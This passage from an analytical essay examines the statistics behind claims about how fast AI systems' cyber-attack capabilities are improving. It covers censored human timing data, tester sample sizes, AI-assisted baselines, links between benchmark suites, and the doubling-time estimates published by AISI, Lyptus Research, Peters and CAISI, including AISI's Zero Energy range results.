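The longest task really takes eight times as long as the shortest, but their stated times differ by a factor of only three. The bias can also hide much of the difference in speed between old and new testers. If a new group needed 8 hours instead of 16 for the longest task, the average successful time would fall only from 5.6 to 4.6 hours.

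The remedy is to treat unfinished attempts as censored, as in the joint model of accuracy and speed. With the same $f$ and $S$ as in that model, and if everyone would eventually finish, the likelihood of all the results is

$$L=\prod_{\text{finished}} f(t_j)\;\prod_{\text{unfinished}} S(c_j).$$

Suppose three testers finish in 2, 4 and 6 hours and two are still working after eight. The geometric mean of the three finishing times is 3.6 hours, but the median that maximises $L$ under the table's assumptions is 6.0 hours. The middle of the five times is also 6 hours, since both unfinished attempts would have taken longer than eight.

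In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) agrees that this kind of analysis would lengthen its task times. The analysis works best when testers stop because they reach the time limit, not because the task looks hopeless. If testers' reasons for stopping are recorded, an analyst can calculate the times with and without the attempts they gave up as hopeless.

Both rounds also need to use the same kind of average. METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise its average times by about 25%, and a difference that size could easily be mistaken for a change in the testers.

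### How many testers are enough

METR used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that the natural logarithm of individual times has a standard deviation of 0.78, or 1.1 doublings. If we round this to one doubling, the average of three testers has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{3}=0.58$ doublings, or a factor of 1.5. The difference between an old group of three and a new group of three has a standard error of 0.82 doublings, or a factor of about 1.8. Its 95% interval extends a factor of three in either direction, so six people can't reliably show whether testers have become twice as fast on one task.

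Averaging the comparison over 20 tasks would reduce the standard error to $0.82/\sqrt{20}=0.18$ doublings, a factor of 1.13, if all the times were independent. They are not independent when the same three people attempt every task, because someone who is fast on one task tends to be fast on others. If a tester's overall speed accounts for half of the variance, the standard error in doublings is

$$SE=\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.5}{n}+\frac{0.5}{N}\right)},$$

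where $n$ is the number of testers in each group and $N$ is the number of attempts per group. The following designs all use 60 attempts per group, three on each of 20 tasks.

| Testers per group | Tasks per tester | Standard error | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | factor of 1.51 | factor of 2.2 |
| 12 | 5 | factor of 1.25 | factor of 1.5 |
| 60 | 1 | factor of 1.13 | factor of 1.3 |

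Comparing groups of three testers could not reliably detect a halving of human times, however many tasks the testers attempted. Increasing each group to twelve made the halving reliably detectable with the same total number of attempts.

The comparison between old and new tasks is much more precise, because each tester's overall speed cancels out when the same people do both. If three testers each attempted 20 old and 20 new tasks, they would measure the difference in average length with a standard error of a factor of 1.09. A small team can link two task sets quite well even if it can't tell whether people have become faster.

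### What evaluators do in practice

Recent suites have few timings for their longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged between three and four times from successful attempts for each timed task longer than a minute, but most of the longer tasks have no human times, according to METR's note on limitations. AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks.

When a task has no measured human time, evaluators usually estimate one. METR found that estimates vary around measured times with a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms, so one estimate carries about half as much information as one timed attempt. Estimates can also share a bias. Kwa and colleagues timed testers on four software tasks that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code.

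Timings are scarce mostly because of their cost. Sixty attempts of up to eight hours could take 480 hours, or $48,000 at $100 an hour, the top rate Lyptus Research advertised. Lyptus asked each professional for at least 6 to 12 hours and offered more than 30 to people with especially suitable skills. If its ten experts had each worked 12 hours, they would have had time for only 15 eight-hour attempts.

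Better reporting of human tests would cost much less than running new ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them and what their qualifications were. It also asks them to describe the testing conditions and any differences from the AI evaluation, or to explain why a human comparison was inappropriate or infeasible. For cyber tasks, publishing the time and outcome of every attempt would also let others repeat the analysis with failures included.

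### Experts with or without AI

Times from early 2022 come from people who worked without today's AI assistants. Continuing that series means forbidding AI, which is becoming difficult. METR (2026) randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

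People who still agree to work without AI may not be typical experts. They might be unusually good at manual work, or out of practice because they normally use AI. If lack of practice makes them slower, task times will rise, and so will AI time horizons, even if AI hasn't improved.

Letting testers use AI makes recruitment easier and reflects how many professionals now work, but the standard they set then changes with every new model. In the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, although neither difference was statistically significant. The true effect could be larger, because AI may have helped slower people finish when they would otherwise have failed and been left out of the comparison.

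Those participants used AI models from 2025 as chatbots. A tester using one of the AI agents that RAND ran later might need little more time than the agent took alone, which was under an hour for every challenge.

A series based on AI-assisted times can therefore make progress look slower. Suppose a system's time horizon grows from one hour to eight, measured in the time people need without AI. If AI help makes people four times as fast over the same period, the horizon in AI-assisted time grows only from one hour to two, which is one doubling instead of three. If human speed with AI rose as fast as the horizon, the series would be flat. The series would still be useful for studying how much people add to what AI can do alone, but would no longer measure AI progress against a fixed standard.

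AI-assisted work is also harder to time. Some of METR's developers worked on unrelated tasks while an agent ran and had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. A tester might spend ten minutes giving instructions and checking results over three hours, so evaluators would have to record both active and elapsed time and use the same measure in every round.

For a long series, time without AI seems the better standard. Randomly assigning a second group to use AI on some of the same tasks could show how much difference AI now makes. If too few people are willing to work without AI, evaluators could give every tester the same archived open-weight model and agent software. That assistant wouldn't improve between rounds, although testers might get better at using it. Times from ordinary competitions can't replace either group's times, because organisers such as CyLab often don't know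 which teams used AI.

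## Testing claims about several years of AI cyber progress

Evaluators usually summarise AI progress in hacking as a doubling time, the number of months it takes the best systems' time horizon to double. If the horizon rises from 10 minutes to 80 in 15 months, it has doubled three times, or once every 5 months. This calculation assumes that a minute of human work represents the same difficulty at the start and the end of the period.

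### The published claims

| Source | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% horizons | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% horizon | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% horizon | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% horizon | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Peters, 2025 | 50% horizon | 2019 to mid-2025 | Roughly 5 months |
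| CAISI, July 2026 | Ability in logits | From OpenAI's o1 onwards | None given |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its 8-month figure as an estimated upper bound, which means progress was at least that fast. In May 2026, AISI added that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both of its trends.

AISI's two estimates can both be right even if the pace did not change between November and February. The 30 months from early 2023 to mid-2025 contain 3.75 doublings at the 8-month rate. If the 4.7-month rate already applied in the last seven of those months, they account for 1.5 doublings, and the first 23 months had a doubling about every 10 months. The November estimate would then be an average of a slower period and a faster one.

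Peters's trend starts in 2019, so his doubling time of 5 months should be compared with Lyptus's 9.8 months. Lyptus's other figure, 5.7 months, is closer to his but covers a different period. Over the 67 months between the first and last models in Peters's study, his rate gives 13.4 doublings and Lyptus's 9.8-month rate gives 6.8, so the total growth differs almost a hundredfold.

CAISI fits a straight line to the estimated abilities of models that surpassed every earlier model from the same country. It shows the line on a chart but doesn't report a slope or a doubling time.

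### Rerunning old models and joining old scores

Comparing a score published in 2025 with one published in 2026 requires a link between suites, unless the tasks, human times and run conditions stayed the same. An evaluator can avoid needing a link by running both old and new models on one current suite.

The next table shows what each series keeps fixed and what connects its early and late results.

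| Series | Tasks | Budget and agent software | Human times | Connection between early and late models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | One private suite | 2.5 million tokens per task, simple agent | Expert estimates in the 2025 report; over a third measured in the 2026 one | Same suite and human times |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks from seven benchmarks | Two million tokens per task | Estimates from ten professionals for calibration | Human times across the benchmarks |
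| Peters | 552 tasks from five benchmarks | One attempt, with 15 or 25 tool calls on puzzles | First-solve times for Cybench, mostly estimates elsewhere | Human times across the benchmarks |
| CAISI | Two older and two newer benchmarks | Inspect's standard agent, with limits that vary by benchmark | Not used | Models with results on both older and newer benchmarks |

Joining scores from different studies can badly distort the rate of progress. Peters's best models had a horizon of about 6 minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus measured 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Together, these figures imply a 32-fold rise in eight months, or a doubling every 1.6 months. Lyptus's own trend since 2024 is less than a third as fast. Most of the apparent jump probably comes from Lyptus's longer human times and larger budget.

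Comparing time horizons at different success rates can also hide progress. AISI's 50% horizon had passed an hour by mid-2025, but its 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was 16 minutes. A reader who compared these two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that AI had become worse at hacking.

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable across evaluators. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, cites OpenAI's results on CVE-Bench, which rose from 40% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a gain of 1.8 logits. But CAISI measured 65.6% for GPT-5 on its version of CVE-Bench. Using CAISI's score as the starting point would reduce the gain to 0.7 logits.

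Some claims about time can be tested without linking benchmarks or knowing how long the tasks take humans. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on a fixed set of 70 of AISI's 96 current tasks, kept to allow historical comparisons. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches with all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens. The comparison measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, but not how quickly the leading models are improving.

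Even if an early model and a recent one take the same suite, only the human times connect them in a time-horizon trend, because the tasks that determine their horizons hardly overlap. GPT-2's horizon depends on the shortest terminal commands, since the model fails almost everything longer. A recent model's horizon depends mainly on puzzles and real vulnerabilities that take people hours.

### How link error changes a doubling time

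Suppose the best horizon was $H_1$ on an old suite and $H_2$ on a new one $T$ months later. If the link between the suites overstates growth by $e$ doublings, the true doubling time is

$$D=\frac{T}{\log_2(H_2/H_1)-e}.$$

In the opening example, the measured horizon rose eightfold in 15 months, so the doubling time $D$ is 5 months if the link is exact. If the new suite's human times are twice as long as they should be relative to the old suite's, then $e=1$, the real rise was fourfold, and the doubling time is 7.5 months. If they are half as long as they should be, the real rise was 16-fold and the doubling time is 3.75 months. If they are eight times as long as they should be, there was no progress.

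The error is symmetrical for the rate, 0.20 ± 0.07 doublings per month, but lopsided for the doubling time in months. It is therefore better to calculate the uncertainty in the rate and then convert it to a doubling time.

The same formula shows how precise a link has to be. In the earlier designs for re-timing old tasks, two groups of twelve testers could measure a change in human speed to within a factor of 1.5, with 95% confidence. That would put the doubling time in the example between 4.2 and 6.2 months. With two groups of three, the factor would be 2.2, and the doubling time would be between 3.6 and 8.1 months.

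An error in linking the tasks' difficulty scales changes the estimated doubling time less when the period is longer. Lyptus's time horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, or 8.6 doublings. If the scale at one end were off by a factor of two relative to the other, the estimated doubling time would change from 9.8 months to only 8.8 or 11.1.

Fitting a line through many models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the models' release dates are evenly spaced and the evaluator switches suites partway through, testing a fraction $q$ of the models on the new suite. A link error of $e$ doublings then changes the fitted rate by

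$$\frac{6q(1-q)\,e}{T}$$

doublings per month. When the switch comes halfway, this is 1.5 times the error in a comparison of the first and last models. In the 15-month example, a twofold link error would give a doubling time of 3.3 or 10 months instead of 5. If only the last tenth of the models took the new suite, the range would be 4.2 to 6.1 months. More models would reduce the random scatter around the line, but every model on the new suite would still have the same link error.

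### Errors that grow with task length

If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. For example, if every time is half what it should be, a rise from 10 minutes to 80 becomes a rise from 5 to 40, which is still eightfold.

This no longer holds if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose early models face short tasks with accurate times, while recent models face long tasks whose estimated times are twice the true ones. The error doubles the recent models' measured horizon but leaves the early models' unchanged, so a real doubling time of 7.5 months looks like 5. This happens even if every model ran on the same suite with the same budget.

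The error can also grow gradually. If each true doubling of task length appears as $k$ doublings in the stated times, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by $k$. With $k=1.2$, a true doubling time of 6 months is measured as 5 months.

The differences between Peters's and Lyptus's times suggest that $k$ can be far from 1. On Cybench, a rough conversion between their times, based on only two tasks, had a slope of 0.35, which would turn a 5-month doubling time into about 14 months. Across all five shared benchmarks, Peters's times run from one second to 25 hours, a range of 16.5 doublings, while Lyptus's cover 12.3. If Lyptus's times were compressed evenly relative to Peters's, his 5-month doubling time would become 6.7 months. The choice of human times could therefore explain some of the gap between his result and Lyptus's 9.8 months, but probably not all of it.

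AISI's times are also least certain for its longest tasks, and it says its expert estimates could be too high or too low. Overestimating the long tasks would make AISI's trend too fast, and underestimating them, as METR's annotators did for four software tasks, would make it too slow.

Leaked solutions can cause a similar error, because newer models have had more chances to train on them. Peters considers it nearly certain that models had seen many of his tasks in training. He cites research that found contamination raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. A 14-point rise from 50% to 64% is 0.58 logits. If a system loses 0.69 logits with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, that rise would make its estimated horizon 1.8 times as long.

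Lyptus's benchmarks are public too. If a leak of that size affected only the newest models it tested, correcting for it would lengthen the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 5.7 months to about 7. AISI's suite is private, so it should be less exposed to leaks.

### How much agreement between series adds

AISI notes that its doubling time of 4.7 months is close to METR's results for software tasks. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from o1-preview onwards, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus's 5.7 months is also fairly close. Together, the three results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but weaker than they would be if the studies were independent.

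If two estimates of a doubling time each have a standard error of one month and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.71 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of 0.95 months, so the second estimate adds almost no precision.

Peters's and Lyptus's errors probably have a lot in common. Lyptus uses all five of Peters's benchmarks, and the two studies share an author and follow METR's method. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that his grants led to the formation of Lyptus Research. Lyptus did replace the human times, so similar results would be some evidence that those times don't matter much, but the results differ over the longest period.

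Agreement between AISI and Lyptus is more informative because AISI's tasks are private and its human times come from different experts. Over 15 months, AISI's rate implies a ninefold rise and Lyptus's a sixfold rise. Errors in the human times could cause a much larger difference than this. But both studies test models from many of the same companies, assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and cap the token budget at a similar level. If the cap limits newer models more than older ones, both studies will underestimate progress.

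CAISI's trend offers a different kind of check because its scale is built from shared models instead of human times. If the trend line rises by $r$ logits a month and success falls by $\beta$ logits with each doubling of human time, the equivalent doubling time is $\beta/r$ months. For example, a rise of 400 points a year is 0.19 logits a month, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 months if $\beta$ is 0.69 and 5.2 months if $\beta$ is 1. A straight line in logits corresponds to a constant doubling time only if $\beta$ is the same for short and long tasks. CAISI would need to publish its slope, and someone would need to estimate $\beta$ on its four benchmarks, before the trend could be used to test the 4.7-month doubling time.

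### Direction and rough pace

All the series support the claim that AI systems have become much better at hacking tasks. AISI's growth since late 2024 would be an illusion only if the human times for long tasks were about nine times too long relative to those for short tasks. For Lyptus's growth since 2024, the error would have to be about 21-fold. Recent models also solve tasks that older ones failed under the same conditions, which shows improvement without relying on human times.

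The rough pace since late 2024 is also fairly well supported. A twofold error in either direction would put AISI's estimated doubling time between 3.6 and 6.9 months, and Lyptus's between 4.6 and 7.4. These are illustrative ranges, not confidence intervals, but they support AISI's conclusion that horizons have doubled "on the order of months, not years".

The pace between 2019 and 2023 is much less certain. Lyptus's horizons for the earliest models depend on tasks that take seconds, and Peters entered zeros for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on every puzzle instead of running the models. Peters calls his results "directionally interesting", which seems fair. His fit has an R² of 0.94, meaning that release date accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But almost any steadily rising series would have a high R² over so wide a range, and a high R² doesn't test whether the human times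 are accurate.

CAISI's line supports the direction of progress, but the rate of progress it shows depends on the unpublished overlap between its older and newer benchmarks. Individual points can also be weak. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Kimi K3's point rests on a single benchmark. Kimi K3 would be one of the last points on a line for Chinese models, and the first and last points affect a slope the most. An ordinary least-squares fit would give Kimi K3 as much weight as a model with results on all four benchmarks.

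### The exact doubling time

None of the studies is precise enough to justify a decimal place in its estimate. AISI answers the concern that it has few models by pointing out that leaving out any one of them only moves its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is evidence that no single model creates the trend, but a confidence interval would be wider than that range.

The jackknife, a standard way to turn leave-one-out results into a standard error, adds up the squared changes from all the omissions. If omitting one model gives 4.1 months and omitting another gives 5.0, the standard error is about 0.6 months or more, however little the other omissions change the result. A rough 95% interval would be at least as wide as 3.5 to 5.9 months. This interval would not account for errors that affect every model, such as overstated human times for the hardest tasks.

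AISI could test for some of those errors by leaving out tasks instead of models, starting with the six longest. It already resamples tasks to calculate each model's error bars. If it also refitted the whole trend to each resample, using the same tasks for every model, it could estimate how much the doubling time depends on which tasks were sampled.

Lyptus's researchers have argued that their estimate understates the rate of progress, according to The Decoder, because GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. But a larger budget raises the estimated rate only if it helps newer models more than older ones. The doubling time would remain 5.7 months if the budget lengthened every model's horizon by the same factor, and would fall to about 4.1 months if it helped only the newest models. AISI has found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the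 researchers are probably right that progress is faster than they estimated. Testing older models at the higher budget would show how much faster.

Peters's doubling time of "roughly 5 months" is also only approximate. He writes that a 6-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years, which is closer to one doubling every 6 months if a week means 168 hours. He also says that his slope almost matches the 7-month doubling time METR had found for software. Over the 67 months of his data, doubling every 5 months would produce 14 times as much total growth as doubling every 7 months.

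CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band around its line, which is meant to contain the whole true line, not just its value on one date. With eight models, this band would be about 31% wider than an ordinary 95% interval for each date. CAISI says that any straight line that leaves the band is rejected at the 95% confidence level. This treats uncertainty more strictly than quoting a single slope, but the usual calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. A bad link between the older and newer benchmarks would move many recent models up or down together, and much of that error would appear as a change in the line's slope.

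### Acceleration

Claims that progress has accelerated are weaker because they require comparing two uncertain rates. Over 15 months, a doubling time of 8 months gives a 3.7-fold rise, while 4.7 months gives a 9.1-fold rise. Overestimating the human times of long tasks by a factor of 2.5 relative to short ones would be enough to make the slower rate look like the faster one.

AISI's two estimates also use different data on how long tasks take humans. The published version of the 8-month trend uses expert estimates, whereas AISI had measured times for over a third of its tasks when it published the 4.7-month figure. AISI could isolate any acceleration by refitting both periods with the same success rate and human times.

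Lyptus's finding that the doubling time shortened from 9.8 to 5.7 months depends heavily on GPT-2. If the 5.7-month rate applies from the start of 2024 to February 2026, those 25 months contain 4.4 of the 8.6 doublings since 2019, and the earlier period had one doubling about every 14 months. But if GPT-2's true horizon was 1 second instead of 30, there were 4.9 more doublings before 2024. The earlier doubling time would then be about 6.5 months, leaving little acceleration. Peters's trend implies a horizon of well under a second for GPT-2, and he fitted one constant rate from 2019 to 2025. The two studies therefore disagree about whether progress accelerated.

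An analyst can also exaggerate acceleration by choosing the trend's starting date after seeing the results. AISI and CAISI have a good reason to start with o1, because it was the first reasoning model. Still, the best test of a new trend is whether it predicts how later models perform.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 provide such a test, and both did better than AISI's trends predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart on which both models are far above the two trend lines but have very wide uncertainty. Their success rates on the longest tasks are close to 100%, so AISI can't tell how far above the trend they are. Both models were also tested on the same six long tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, both estimated time horizons are too long, and one model's result does little to confirm the other's. AISI says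 it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's simulated networks, which it doesn't use to calculate horizons, provide further evidence of a jump. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step corporate network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the version AISI had tested before. Chance could easily explain that difference. But the later version also completed an industrial network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concludes that a new version of an existing model can noticeably change its estimates. Each point on the trend should therefore have the date of the version tested.

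### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated network so far (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026). According to AISI, this network has stronger security controls than the earlier 32-step one and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

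Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve this network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A failed forecast is useful evidence about the pace of AI progress because nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results. However, AISI may have misjudged the network's difficulty rather than the pace of progress.

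The network was also easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position, and that AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. There were no human defenders. But AISI considers the results a lower bound and says better agent software or larger budgets could improve them.

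The results don't show whether the doubling time has changed. When one model always succeeds and another always fails, the results give only a minimum for the gap between them, and a single network can't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The token budgets also differ, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in AISI's horizon series.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI believes progress in hacking is accelerating and sees no sign that the acceleration will ease. The results are consistent with that view, but also with rapid progress at a constant rate.

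Since April, AISI has built several harder networks that could help measure the pace. If it ran the same models on all of them, including models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, the results could connect the 32-step network to Zero Energy in a chain. Giving models credit for partial progress would help where every model either always succeeds or always fails. AISI would still need human completion times for the new networks to express progress as a doubling time.
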